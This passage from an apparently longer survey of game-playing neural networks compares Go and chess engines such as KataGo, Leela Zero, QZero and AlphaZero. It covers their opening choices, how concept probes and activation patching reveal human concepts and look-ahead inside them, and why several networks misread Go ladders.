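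Based on these numbers, the two self-taught networks could agree with each other on anywhere from 0.3% to 97.7% of positions. The lower bound holds because both must match the professional, and therefore each other, on at least $49.0 + 51.3 - 100 = 0.3\%$ of positions. The upper bound holds because only one matches the professional on at least $51.3 - 49.0 = 2.3\%$ of positions, and there they must disagree. Measuring the rate directly would take little compute. KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all have public networks, and one could run them on the same few thousand positions, first without search and then with a fixed number of visits.

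### Opening books for the 9×9 board

The true value of an opening is easier to approximate on a smaller board. KataGo's developers have published opening books, large trees of analysed positions, for several small boards. They have no proof that the lines are optimal, but the method is more thorough than an ordinary search. According to KataGo's page on the books, the engine finds the move it rates highest at each chosen position, then searches again with that move banned to examine moves it would normally neglect. The 9×9 books used searches of up to 500,000 visits and a network with about three months of extra training on that board size.

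According to KataGo's *9x9 Highlights and Discoveries*, Black has four first moves that appear equally good: the 4-4, 5-5, 4-5 and 3-5 points. Under area scoring, each puts Black seven points ahead, so a komi of 7 makes the game a draw. Strong programs most often choose 4-4. They almost never choose 3-5, probably because Black must then play more accurately to hold the draw, as White apparently must in the King's Gambit in chess.

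Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program CrazyStone, had published a 9×9 book earlier. It was built with a different network and, according to Coulom (2020) in *Crazy Stone is playing on CGOS 9x9*, with searches of 400,000 playouts (simulated lines of play) at every position. KataGo's developers report that the two books agree on many of the main lines but also differ at many points. They neither list nor count the differences, so the comparison supports only broad agreement.

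KataGo's changing evaluation of the 3-4 point is better documented. Older networks initially rated it poorly as a first move, but rated it playable after deep analysis. An earlier attempt at an opening book found no refutation in hundreds of millions of visits, although Black's path to a draw was very narrow. The specially trained network then found a new extension for White that seems to win. The developers are far from certain of this, and they mention positions in these lines that older KataGo networks badly misevaluated. In February 2026 they enlarged the 9×9 books by about 70%, and several lines changed from a draw to a win for one side, or the reverse. Two engines that agreed about the 3-4 point in 2022 might therefore have shared a mistake.

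Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, trained the Go program SAI on the 9×9 board in two separate runs, each from random weights. Both runs estimated the fair komi at 7 points, the same figure as KataGo's later books, but they produced different openings. In one, Black started on the 4-4 point, White took the diagonally opposite 4-4 point, and Black attached a stone to it, which is also the main line in KataGo's book. In the other, Black started on the 5-5 point in the centre. Both first moves are among the four that KataGo rates as optimal, so the runs differed only where the game seems to allow more than one best move.

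This comparison is less controlled than the one in chess because the team also changed the network size and several settings between runs. Results on the 7×7 board are still consistent with the same pattern. Morandin and colleagues had more than ten successful runs on that board and report high reproducibility. The best networks found a fair komi of about 9 points and opened with the moves that strong human analysts believe are perfect. KataGo's developers think 9×9 is the smallest square board with more than one optimal first move, which would leave the 7×7 runs only one best first move to find and much less room to differ.

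On 7×7, training with few search visits could get stuck on a wrong opening sequence instead of converging. Morandin and colleagues mention a common belief that programs built on Leela Zero's method tend to settle on a nearly optimal sequence of first moves. To counter this on 9×9, they searched the initial position more deeply and forced more variety in the visits.

### QZero, a different learning algorithm

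All the engines so far learn by imitating the results of a tree search. QZero does not. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, trained it with Q-learning, in which a single network estimates $Q(s,a)$, the final reward to expect after playing move $a$ in position $s$. If the move leads to position $s'$, training pushes the estimate toward

$$y = r - \sum_{a'} \pi(a'\mid s')\,\bigl[\,Q(s',a') - \alpha \log \pi(a'\mid s')\,\bigr]$$

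The reward $r$ is zero until the game ends, and the minus sign in front of the sum works as in the minimax formula. The term with $\alpha$ adds a small bonus for keeping several moves in play. The program chooses its moves from the same estimates:

$$\pi(a\mid s) \propto e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$$

Unlike AlphaZero's rule, this one gives two moves with equal $Q$ equal probability, so a chance preference between them should not survive on its own. In practice, this would require very accurate estimates of $Q$. Liu and Wang set $\alpha$ to 0.081, and a narrow win and a narrow loss differ by about 10.7 units of reward. An error of 0.2, equivalent to about two percentage points of winning probability, would make one of two equal moves about 12 times as likely as the other.

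QZero trained for five months on seven graphics processors, one playing games and six updating the network. Training needed a start-up phase in which the network learned directly from the final results of games. All three attempts with this phase succeeded, while the network's outputs collapsed to identical values in all three attempts without it. Playing without search, QZero reached 5 dan, a strong amateur rank, on an online Go server. Liu and Wang estimate that this rank corresponds to an Elo rating of 2,000 to 2,100, about 1,000 points below AlphaGo Zero's network without search.

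QZero also learned to play in the corners first. Liu and Wang's move probabilities are concentrated in the corners early in the game and shift toward the centre later. QZero trained without tree search or human games, so neither can explain the habit. Its network could still be a source, because it is nearly the same as AlphaGo Zero's smaller network apart from the inputs and outputs. But the simplest explanation is the geometry of the board, since territory takes the fewest stones to enclose in the corners, whatever the learning method.

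Human beginners also learn early to play in the corners first, so a program needs only amateur strength to show this pattern. QZero is not strong enough to settle finer questions, such as whether a different algorithm would arrive at the early 3-3 invasion or finish it the way AlphaGo Zero does. Leela Zero's play on these points changed several times as it improved. QZero was still improving steadily when Liu and Wang tested it, and they do not analyse its joseki.

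### Playing to win and playing for points

The engines also differ in what they try to maximise. Liu and Wang added a small bonus for the margin of victory to QZero's reward, because earlier programs stopped competing for points once a game was decided. SAI's model of a game explains that behaviour. It gives the probability of winning as

$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta m}}$$

where $m$ is the expected lead in points, including komi, and $\beta$ measures how certain that lead is. Take $\beta = 1$. A player who is one point ahead and carelessly gives up three points falls from a 73% chance of winning to 12%. A player who is ten points ahead and makes the same mistake falls from 99.995% to 99.91%. An engine that maximises only its chance of winning can hardly tell the careless move from the best one.

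SAI can switch between playing to win and playing for a larger margin without retraining. When ahead, it can search as if the game were closer than it is, which makes each point count again. Morandin and colleagues tested this with three strong networks against a much weaker one. As White, the strong networks won by an average of 7.5 points when playing only to win. When the search treated every position as even, they won by an average of up to 31.2 points and lost very little strength against this opponent. Against equal opponents, the same setting led to many losses because it favoured risky moves. The team also had people compare SAI's play with that of Leela Zero, which plays only to win, and reports that SAI made fewer suboptimal moves.

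KataGo's training includes a small extra reward for score, which flattens out for large margins. At the start of every search, KataGo re-centres the reward curve on the score the network predicts, so a few more points always increase the reward. Wu added this reward to make KataGo more useful for handicap games and for analysing human play.

A score bonus should matter much less in the opening than in the endgame. While a game is close, every point changes the chance of winning, so rewarding both points and wins favors nearly the same moves as rewarding wins alone. This may be why KataGo's corner openings are not obviously different from those of the other engines, despite its different objective.

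A finer scoring rule can narrow the choice of moves even in the opening. KataGo's 9×9 books come in two versions, one for area scoring and one for Japanese rules, which count surrounded territory and captured stones. On a board with an odd number of points, Japanese leads of six and seven both normally become a lead of seven under area scoring. A player can therefore often lose a point under Japanese rules without losing any under area scoring. In one position after a 5-5 opening, White has 14 or 15 replies that seem optimal under area scoring, but only eight under Japanese rules.

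Training runs with the same objective can differ in how aggressively they play as well as in which moves they choose. In the forum thread *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, KataGo's author remarks that different runs seem to come out randomly a little more aggressive or a little more cautious. This affected KataGo's forecast of the final score. If Black passes on the first move, the loss should be about 14 points, twice the fair komi, but KataGo put it at 20. The network predicted that the player who was behind would take risks later and lose another six points on average. Since the size of that extra loss depended on how aggressive each run was, he proposed reporting how many points it would take to make the game even instead.

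## Human chess concepts inside separately trained networks

Two chess networks that prefer different openings can still have learned the same things about a position, such as whose king is in danger. Researchers test this by fitting concept probes to a network's activations, the numbers it computes between its input and its outputs. The most relevant study is *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, which probed the networks from two of DeepMind's training runs.

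### How a concept probe works

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any rule that turns a position into a number. "White has both bishops" gives 1 or 0, while mobility, a measure of how freely the pieces can move, gives a score on a scale. The team took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8's handcrafted evaluation and programmed 116 more, such as forks (one piece attacking two others) and passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop). They then did the following:

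1. They drew positions from 100,000 human games and calculated the concept's value $c$ in each.
2. They fed each position to the network and recorded its activations $\mathbf{z}$ at one depth. AlphaZero's network has 20 blocks of layers, and each block outputs 16,384 activations.
3. On up to 100,000 of these positions, they fitted a probe that predicts $c$ as a weighted sum of the activations, $\hat{c} = \mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{z} + b$.
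4. They scored the probe on 30,000 positions that it had not been fitted to.
5. They repeated this for every block and for many saved versions of the network, to see where in the network and when in training each concept appears.

For concepts on a scale, fitting the probe means minimising

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{z}_n + b - c_n\bigr)^2 + \lambda\bigl(\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_1 + |b|\bigr)$$

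The second term adds up the sizes of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero, so the probe is "sparse" and relies on a small share of the activations. Without this limit, a probe with 16,384 inputs could fit its training positions partly by coincidence. The score on the new positions is

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (c_m - \hat{c}_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m - \bar{c})^2}$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the concept's average value. Suppose four positions have mobility scores of 0, 2, 4 and 6, and the probe predicts 1, 2, 4 and 5. Its squared errors add up to 2. Guessing the average of 3 every time would give 20, so $r^2 = 1 - 2/20 = 0.9$. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, the team rescaled accuracy so that guessing again scores 0.

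A high probe score does not prove that the network computed the concept, because the position already contains all the information a probe could find, and the network can only make it easier to read. McGrath and colleagues therefore also trained probes on the raw input. Those probes can count one side's pieces, so finding that count inside the network is little evidence that the network computed it. As a second control, they replaced the concept with random numbers to check that the probes could not fit just any target.

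The choice of positions could also matter, since human games may contain unusually many of the patterns that people have named. *Reinforcement Learning in an Adaptable Chess Environment for Detecting Human-understandable Concepts* (2022) used the same method on two self-taught agents for small chess variants. No database of human games exists for these variants, so the paper took its positions from the agents' own games.

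### What AlphaZero's network encodes, and when

A probe can read Stockfish 8's total evaluation, which combines all of its handcrafted features, from AlphaZero's network with $r^2$ above 0.75. This holds from the tenth block onward once the network has trained for at least 64,000 of its million steps. The $r^2$ is very low early in training, starts to rise substantially after 16,000 steps, and levels off at about 128,000. Many other concepts start to become readable at around 32,000 steps.

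The probes largely failed on several pawn concepts, such as how many pawns stand on squares of the same colour as their side's bishop. The sparsity limit may partly explain this, because there are many pawns and information about them may be spread over many activations.

McGrath and colleagues examined the 12 positions where the probe most overestimated Stockfish's score for White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore such captures because its search plays out exchanges before applying the formula. AlphaZero's search has no such rule, so its network has to account for them. What a network needs to encode therefore depends partly on its search, and two strong engines could encode different things just because they search differently.

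A separate analysis asked which concepts AlphaZero's evaluation depends on. Here the team skipped the activations and predicted the value output $v$ directly from a list of concept scores $\mathbf{c}$:

$$\hat{v} = \tanh(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{c} + b)$$

The tanh function keeps the prediction between −1 and 1. Repeating the fit for successive versions of the network shows how the weights change. Material, the total worth of the pieces, begins to matter at about 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility follow from about 32,000. When the list included only differences in piece counts, the weights had settled by 128,000 steps near the values that beginners learn: three pawns for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen.

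Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, gave a similar account after studying random samples of games between versions of the network. He had not yet seen any of these measurements. He judged that the version from step 16,000 had a crude grasp of material, and the one from step 32,000 had a solid grasp but misjudged attacks on the king. Later versions handled such attacks better.

McGrath and colleagues repeated this probing on a second training run with a different seed. They report "remarkable consistency" between the runs, with matching plots of how readable each concept is and when and where it appears. They compared the plots by eye and give no figure for the agreement, and they tested only two runs, both of the same design. This is still the best evidence that separate runs converge on human concepts, because neither run learned from human games or another engine.

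It makes sense that the runs agree about material but split over the Ruy Lopez. A network that ignored material would predict results badly in almost every game, while the choice between two equally good openings has almost no effect on its performance.

### From readable to used

A probe can succeed even if the network never uses the information the probe finds. It may also detect something that merely accompanies the concept. For example, a probe for "the king is in danger" might detect that the queens are still on the board, which would work well on most positions. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method measures correlation and cannot tell these cases apart.

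*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) also tested whether a program uses human concepts when it plays. It examined an AlphaZero-type program that had learned Hex, a simpler board game, on a 9×9 board. Two players take turns filling cells, and each tries to build a chain between their own two sides of the board. The study chose nine patterns that human players learn. One is the bridge, in which two stones have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player can connect the stones through the other.

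The team used a stricter control than random targets. They trained a second probe on boards where every cell had been moved to another place, always using the same scrambled map. These boards carry the same information, but their patterns no longer mean anything in Hex. The team counted only the accuracy that the original probe achieved beyond the second one.

To test whether the program used each pattern, Lovering and colleagues built 100 positions per pattern in which the program would win if it completed the pattern and lose if it didn't. By the end of training, the program could use all the patterns that help a player connect. It did worse with dead cells, which are empty cells that can't affect the result whoever fills them. It still wasted moves on them in 25% of the tests, and probes also detected this concept less accurately. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the program has no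 reason to avoid a wasted move that doesn't change the outcome. Morandin and colleagues made the same complaint about Go programs that play only to win. A very strong program may therefore lack a concept that matters to people but doesn't affect the reward.

The program also began passing the tests before the probes improved. The search seems to have found the patterns first, and the network then learned them by training to predict the search's moves. If AlphaZero's chess networks learn the same way, part of the agreement between runs comes from using the same search algorithm.

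Lovering and colleagues did not check whether the program also misplayed the boards where the probes failed. To show that a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information inside the network and see whether its move changes.

### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, made such changes in Leela Chess Zero to test whether its network looks ahead to future moves even without search. The version they studied is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so they could alter what the network stores about a single square.

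The team started from 900,000 chess puzzles with one winning move. They kept the 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker Leela network did not, since these were the most likely to require look-ahead. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered copy with a different best move. They then used a method called activation patching, in which they ran the network on both versions and copied the activations for one square, at one layer, from the altered puzzle into the original. If the network's confidence in the right move fell sharply, the activations for that square must have held information the network needed. The team counted each player's move separately, so the third move is the solver's second.

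Copying the square where the piece would land on the third move had an unusually large effect. In the tenth layer, it reduced the log odds of the correct first move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by an average of 1.88, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Apart from that square, the first move's landing square and the square the team had altered, copying the most important square in each puzzle reduced the log odds by an average of only 0.55.

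Jenner and colleagues also found that one attention head, a component that passes information between squares, often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. They then trained a probe to predict the third move's landing square. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

This network learned by imitating the search results of an earlier Leela model, not by playing against itself. Its look-ahead may be a compressed copy of that search, although AlphaZero's networks also train to match the results of a search. McGrath and colleagues found a modest parallel in AlphaZero, where probes could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. The two programs use the same method but trained on different games, so the parallel is fairly good evidence that networks trained to predict a search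 learn to encode some of what the search would find.

Cruz (2025) extended the analysis to longer sequences in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorting the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. In type 112 puzzles, the opponent's reply lands where the first move did, usually to capture the piece, and the third move goes elsewhere. In type 123 puzzles, all three squares differ.

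The results depended heavily on the puzzle type. The attention head Jenner and colleagues had singled out was the most important one in type 112 but mattered much less in the others. It also mattered more when the sequence ended in checkmate. Another head in the same layer contributed mainly in longer sequences without checkmate. Patching showed that the fifth move's square affected the first move in most types of longer puzzle. Probes detected the seventh move's square only slightly better than in a random network.

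Cruz also tested 609 puzzles in which the network was split about evenly between two good moves. Disrupting the landing square of one move made the network more likely to play the other. Disrupting the follow-up to one move often had the same effect, which suggests that the network compares more than one line of play.

Cruz cautions that this could be real planning or sophisticated pattern matching, and the experiments cannot settle which. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) also finds that learned priors can override the network's look-ahead when it chooses a move. Cruz studied the same network as Jenner and colleagues, so the later study confirms and refines the earlier one but does not add another independent case. The patchwork of specialised heads gives little reason to expect another network to carry out look-ahead with the same parts.

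### Networks that learned from other engines or from people

Researchers have also found human concepts in networks that learned from other engines or from people. Those concepts may have come from the training data.

According to *Chess AI* (2021), the small network that Stockfish adopted in version 12 learned to predict the engine's handcrafted evaluation after a search of moderate depth. Human programmers had written mobility and king safety into that evaluation, so the network should contain those concepts. Later versions learned from Leela's evaluations and are therefore no more independent.

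The Stockfish network is more useful for testing the probes. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, probed it and compared its evaluations with those of the handcrafted formula. Pálsson's later thesis, *Útskýringar fyrir Gervigreinda Leikjaspilunar Agenta* (2024), reports only a moderate correlation between how well a probe predicts a concept and how important the concept is. Ranking concepts by $r^2$ is therefore a poor way to identify what drives an engine's play.

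*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) examines a transformer with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level without search. DeepMind had trained it to predict Stockfish's evaluations of moves. The team probed it for six strategic ideas, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (advanced squares where a knight is hard to drive away), using positions from ordinary chess and 240 from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting places and so makes memorised openings useless.

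On ordinary positions, the best type of probe was right 77% to 86% of the time, depending on the concept. When Lomasov and colleagues applied the same probes to Chess960, accuracy for knight outposts fell from 84% to 72%. They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns more than on abstract concepts. They describe the overall drop as 10% to 20%, but their results for this type of probe show drops of only 4 to 11 percentage points. Part of the drop could come from the probes, because a probe fitted to ordinary positions may fail on unusual ones even if the network handles them well. Probes trained only on Chess960 positions did no better, but they had very few examples to learn from.

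The same study found that concepts were easiest to read in the early layers, where accuracy was 70% to 85%. Accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% by layer 15 of 18, and the paper calls the deeper layers "alien". A few concepts follow a similar pattern in AlphaZero's network, where threats and material imbalance are most readable in the early blocks and much less so later. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses these concepts as intermediate steps, then discards them or stores them in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

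The Maia networks learned to imitate human players, so finding human concepts in them is unsurprising. *Playing Dumb* (2026) checks the internal features of one of them, Maia-2, against 93 labelled chess concepts.

| Network | What it learned from | Value as evidence of independent discovery |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, chess (two runs) | Its own games | Strong, but both runs share one design |
| AlphaZero-type program, Hex | Its own games | Strong, but for a different game |
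| Leela Chess Zero, transformer version | Search results of an earlier Leela model | Moderate; separate from AlphaZero's data |
| Stockfish's network | Stockfish's handcrafted evaluation, later Leela's evaluations | Weak |
| 270-million-weight transformer | Stockfish's evaluations | Weak |
| Maia-2 | Human games | None |

### Concepts that grandmasters had to learn from AlphaZero

A probe can only find concepts that someone has thought to look for. Two networks could match on every human concept and still differ in everything else they have learned, which seems to be a lot. McGrath and colleagues also split AlphaZero's activations into 36 recurring patterns per block without using human labels. They could interpret some of the patterns in early blocks, such as one that marks the squares a piece can reach along a diagonal, but most of those in later blocks remain unexplained.

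Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. According to a Lichess blog post, they selected positions from AlphaZero's games in which an older version, rated 75 Elo points lower, chose a different move. A player rated 75 points lower scores about 39% against the stronger one, so the older version was already very good, and the network must have learned late whatever separated the two. The team extracted concepts from these positions and taught them to four of the world's top grandmasters.

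This limits what we can conclude from the agreement between the two probed runs. The concepts both runs share with human players are mostly ones they learned early. Material and king safety matter in nearly every game, and a network could hardly play well without them. The concepts that Schut and colleagues extracted are subtler and affect results less, so training favors them less strongly, and another run might have learned different ones.

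The grandmasters could learn the concepts, which suggests that the concepts aren't just quirks of one network's internal structure. But four people is a small sample, and they could have learned either something true about chess or one program's playing style. Testing whether a network trained from another seed chooses the same moves in the same positions would help distinguish these two possibilities.

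### Comparing two networks directly

Two networks can represent a concept differently and still get equal probe scores, because researchers fit a separate probe to each network. If network B's activations are a rotated version of network A's, so that $\mathbf{z}_B = R\,\mathbf{z}_A$, then for any probe $\mathbf{w}$ on A, the probe $R\mathbf{w}$ on B makes the same predictions. This difference is harmless because both networks hold the same information in different coordinates. But probe scores can also match when the networks differ in more important ways.

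*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) proposes a direct measure called centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Both networks process the same positions. Their activations go into tables $X$ and $Y$, with one row per position and one column per activation, and each column is shifted to have an average of zero. In its simplest form, the measure is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

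where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1, and it is 1 if one network's activations are a rotated copy of the other's.

CKA can be low even when linear probes find the same concepts in both networks. Let $m$ stand for material and $k$ for king safety, and suppose that they are uncorrelated and vary equally. Network A has two activations, $10m$ and $k$, while network B has $m$ and $10k$. A linear probe can recover both concepts perfectly from either network, yet CKA is only $200/10{,}001$, or about 0.02, because most of the variance comes from material in A and from king safety in B. CKA can also be high when one network lacks a concept. If B instead had $10m$ and an unrelated signal as weak as A's $k$, CKA would be 0.9999 even though B contained nothing about king safety. A proper comparison of two chess networks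 would therefore need both CKA and probes.

In image-recognition networks, CKA found matching layers that earlier measures had missed, between networks trained from different random weights and even between networks with different architectures. Chess networks may well show the same thing, but no published study seems to have compared separately trained ones in this way.

The closest study is *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024), which correlates internal features across the layers of a 10-layer Leela-type model at four stages of training. It found that the earlier layers contain more of the features that carry over from one stage to another. However, successive versions of one model inherit most of their weights, so some similarity is inevitable.

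Comparing networks layer by layer is also difficult because a network can do the same computation at different depths. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied Maia-3, which takes a player's rating as an input and imitates a player of that strength. Litman switched off each attention head in turn to measure how much it contributed to finding a knight fork. When the rating input rose from 700 to 2,500, the average depth of these contributions shifted by 0.88 layers in the eight-layer network, even though its weights stayed the same. Two separately trained networks could therefore compute the same concept at different depths, so a fair comparison would have to test every layer of one against every layer of the other. Leela's public networks would make this possible, as long as the ones chosen had not learned from the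 same games.

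## Ladders, a Go pattern that several networks misread

Human beginners learn ladders in their first Go lessons, but several self-taught engines learned them late and never completely. Separately trained chess networks, by contrast, learned about material and king safety early, as human players do.

### A ladder on a small board

Take a 7×7 board with a White stone on C3 and Black stones on B3, B4 and C2. The White stone has two liberties, C4 and D3. Black plays D3 and threatens to capture on the next move, a threat that Go players call atari. White can only save the stone by extending to C4, which brings it back to two liberties. Black then plays C5, White has to play D4, Black plays E4, White has to play D5, and the chase continues up the diagonal. After 14 moves the board looks like this, with X for Black and O for White:

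```
7  . . . . X O a
6  . . . X O O X
5  . . X O O X .
4  . X O O X . .
3  . X O X . . .
2  . . X . . . .
1  . . . . . . .
   A B C D E F G
```

White has reached the edge with one liberty left, and Black captures all eight stones by playing at *a*.

Now suppose White already had a stone on F6. The first nine moves are the same, but White's next extension, to E6, connects to that stone and gives the group three liberties. Black can't give atari, and the chase has left weaknesses in Black's position. White can play E3, for example, and threaten the stones on D3 and E4 at once. A stone like the one on F6 is called a ladder breaker. On a full-size board it can be a dozen points away from where the ladder starts.

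Beginners learn to read ladders early because misjudging one badly hurts either side's position and checking one is easy. Every move is forced, so a player only has to follow the diagonal until it meets a stone or the edge of the board.

### Why the engines find ladders hard

A convolutional network updates each point of the board from the points next to it. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) notes that information in Leela Zero's network can travel at most two points per block of layers. A shallow network therefore can't take a distant ladder breaker into account.

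A deeper network can, but it also has to get every step right. If Black's second threat in the example came from D4 instead of C5, White would extend to C5, gain three liberties and escape. Tian and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks lack the right inductive bias (a built-in tendency toward certain kinds of solution) for ladders and memorise particular cases instead. According to Facebook AI, the network probably needs extra training for each extra length of ladder.

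Search can correct a network's misreading of a ladder only if it follows one narrow line to the end. A ladder that crosses the whole board takes about 60 moves, and each visit adds only one new position, so the search needs at least 60 visits in that line. If it picked the right move 95% of the time at each step, it would get all 60 right only about 5% of the time. Real searches do better because they return to promising lines, but they have to reread the same ladder in every variation where it appears, while a person reads it once and remembers the answer.

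Self-play may not teach a network to read ladders either. In the forum thread *Leela Zero Stuck* (2018), Bill Spight suggested "mutual blindness" as an explanation. If neither side can tell whether a ladder works, they may never play it out, and the network never learns the result. Strong programs also have little reason to play ladders out, because the side that would lose avoids the chase.

### Late learning in AlphaGo Zero and ELF OpenGo

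Silver and colleagues were surprised that AlphaGo Zero understood ladders only "much later in training" than other basic ideas. After 19 hours its games already showed the fundamentals of life and death, influence and territory. Silver and colleagues don't say when it learned ladders or how often it misread them.

A DeepMind paper quoted in the thread *Deep learning and ladder blindness* lists a feature that "computes the outcome of a ladder search" among the original AlphaGo's inputs. AlphaGo Master also received ladder information, according to a post in the *Leela Zero progress thread*. AlphaGo Zero's network received only the stones, their recent history and whose turn it was.

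Tian and colleagues measured how often ELF OpenGo made ladder mistakes over the course of its training. They collected 100 games with ladders from an online server for Go programs, where an early version of their engine had played. From each game they took the position that decided the ladder and made eight versions of it by rotation and reflection. They then tested saved networks from the whole training run on these positions.

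The error rate fluctuated a lot. It generally fell while the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) stayed fixed, rose after the team reduced the learning rate, and then fell again. Searching 6,400 positions per move instead of 1,600 generally helped, but the engine still made mistakes late in training, after millions of self-play games. The fluctuation is more consistent with the network memorising cases than with it learning a general rule, which it should have kept once learned.

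The team chose these positions to be difficult, so the error rate is a poor guide to how often ELF misread ladders in ordinary games. Despite this weakness, an early version won all 20 of its games against four professionals. Its estimate of its chances did sometimes drop suddenly, which Tian and colleagues attribute to weaknesses such as ladders.

### Leela Zero from 5 to 40 blocks

Leela Zero copied AlphaGo Zero's inputs, which included no ladder information. In January 2018, Uberdude reported in *Leela Zero Stuck* that the network was having trouble with ladders against a human on a public server. Uberdude also noticed that it had played a "ladder breaker" that didn't break the ladder. The network seemed to have learned what breakers look like without checking whether they work.

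The most detailed test is *How LZ reads out ladders*, by a hobbyist called xela, who ran seven Leela Zero networks from different stages of the project at 2,000 visits each on two positions with the same fight in one corner. White should start a ladder in one position but not in the other, where a distant Black stone breaks it.

| Network | Blocks | Prior for the ladder move when it works | Prior when it is broken | Visits to the broken ladder move | Plays the broken ladder? |
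|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 28% | 29% | 239 | No |
| 57 | 5 | 54% | 57% | 494 | No |
| 91 | 6 | 53% | 54% | 494 | No |
| 116 | 10 | 50% | 47% | 1,852 | Yes |
| 157 | 15 | 88% | 93% | 1,983 | Yes |
| 173 | 20 | 78% | 82% | 1,943 | Yes |
| 258 | 40 | 97% | 3% | 4 | No |

In the first six networks, the prior was nearly the same whether the ladder worked or not. Only the 40-block network's prior clearly depended on the other side of the board.

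Surprisingly, the smallest networks avoided the mistake that the mid-sized ones made. Networks 57 and 91 read the ladder to the end and found that it failed. Network 116 read only a few moves, estimated White's chances at 79% and stopped. Its prior was sharp enough to end the reading early, but too inaccurate to judge the ladder without reading it out.

Network 45 avoided the broken ladder but also failed to play the working one, often because it gave atari from the wrong side. When xela let it search the working ladder for a million visits, it put 967,909 of them on a different move and 13,831 on the ladder. It still chose the wrong move, so more search is a slow way to correct a bad prior.

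Distance alone doesn't explain why the middle networks failed. The breaker was about 12 points from the ladder move, so information could cross the gap in about six blocks. The larger networks had also trained on more games, so the test can't separate the effect of size from that of training. Uberdude also pointed out that network 258 might simply have learned that a Black stone in the far corner is bad for this ladder, and suggested moving the stone one point at a time to test this.

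Du's study partly answers that objection. It tested a 40-block Leela Zero network without search on 50 pairs of positions, varying where the ladder started and where the breaker stood. The geometric mean of the probabilities the network gave the ladder move was 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. So the network had learned to detect simple breakers in many places, without being given any ladder information as input.

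Du then used activation patching, the method from the Leela Chess Zero experiments, to find where the network does this. Du copied one of the network's 256 channels (sets of activations covering the whole board) from the position with a breaker into the one without. Doing this in only the first five blocks produced 79.9% of the drop in log probability. The channel behaved almost the same when Du moved a stone so that there was no ladder on the board, so it seems to detect stones along a diagonal rather than work through the moves of the chase. It also covered only one of the four directions a ladder can take, and the network appears to have learned similar channels for the others separately.

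A diagonal check like this works for single-stone breakers but could fail in more complicated positions. Du also found that judgement was much worse when the part of the ladder already on the board was shorter or longer than usual, and attributes the trouble with long ones to their rarity in real games.

Later Leela Zero networks still misread some ladders. In xela's thread, the user ez4u tested network 266 on the position with the working ladder. After White started the ladder, ez4u had Black play a ladder breaker on the far side of the board. White needed to deal with the ladder but answered the new stone locally. In 1.3 million visits, the search explored Black's escape only three times. A 15-block KataGo network handled the same position in 252 visits.

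Changing the type of network may also help. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), Ju, Wu and colleagues predicted ladder outcomes with 59% accuracy from the activations of a convolutional network and 80% from those of a partly transformer-based one, though both networks had learned from human games.

### KataGo's ladder inputs

Wu's remedy in KataGo was a hand-written routine, outside the network, that checks whether a ladder works. The network receives the results as four extra maps of the board. Three mark the stones that a ladder can capture in the current position and in the positions one and two turns earlier. The fourth marks the moves that would catch the opponent in a ladder. In the 7×7 example with Black to play, the routine would mark White's stone on C3 as capturable and D3 as the move that catches it. With the extra White stone on F6,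 both marks would disappear.

Wang and colleagues say this solved the ladder problem in KataGo. KataGo's reliability with ordinary ladders therefore comes from human knowledge written into the program. Leela Zero's 40-block networks show that a larger network and more self-play can reduce the weakness without such help, but ez4u's test shows that some of the weakness remained.

Wu did not test the ladder inputs separately, so it isn't clear how much they contribute to KataGo's strength. In a shorter training run, Wu removed all the Go-specific inputs, which also include liberties, and two small optimisations for the end of the game. That run needed about 1.55 times as much training to reach the same strength.

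The inputs can also mislead an engine in rare positions where a player should chase a broken ladder anyway because the forcing moves help capture stones on the other side of the board. An engine whose inputs mark the ladder as broken will spend less effort reading it.

KataGo can still misread a ladder that depends on a more complicated tactic. *KataGo Ladder Blindness*, by sunshower, describes a 40-block network that chose a losing move after more than 500,000 visits because it misjudged a ladder several moves later. KataGo's developer replied that this was a misread tactic, not exactly a blind spot. An earlier KataGo network had no trouble with the position, so the error depended on the particular network.

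### A shared difficulty with different errors

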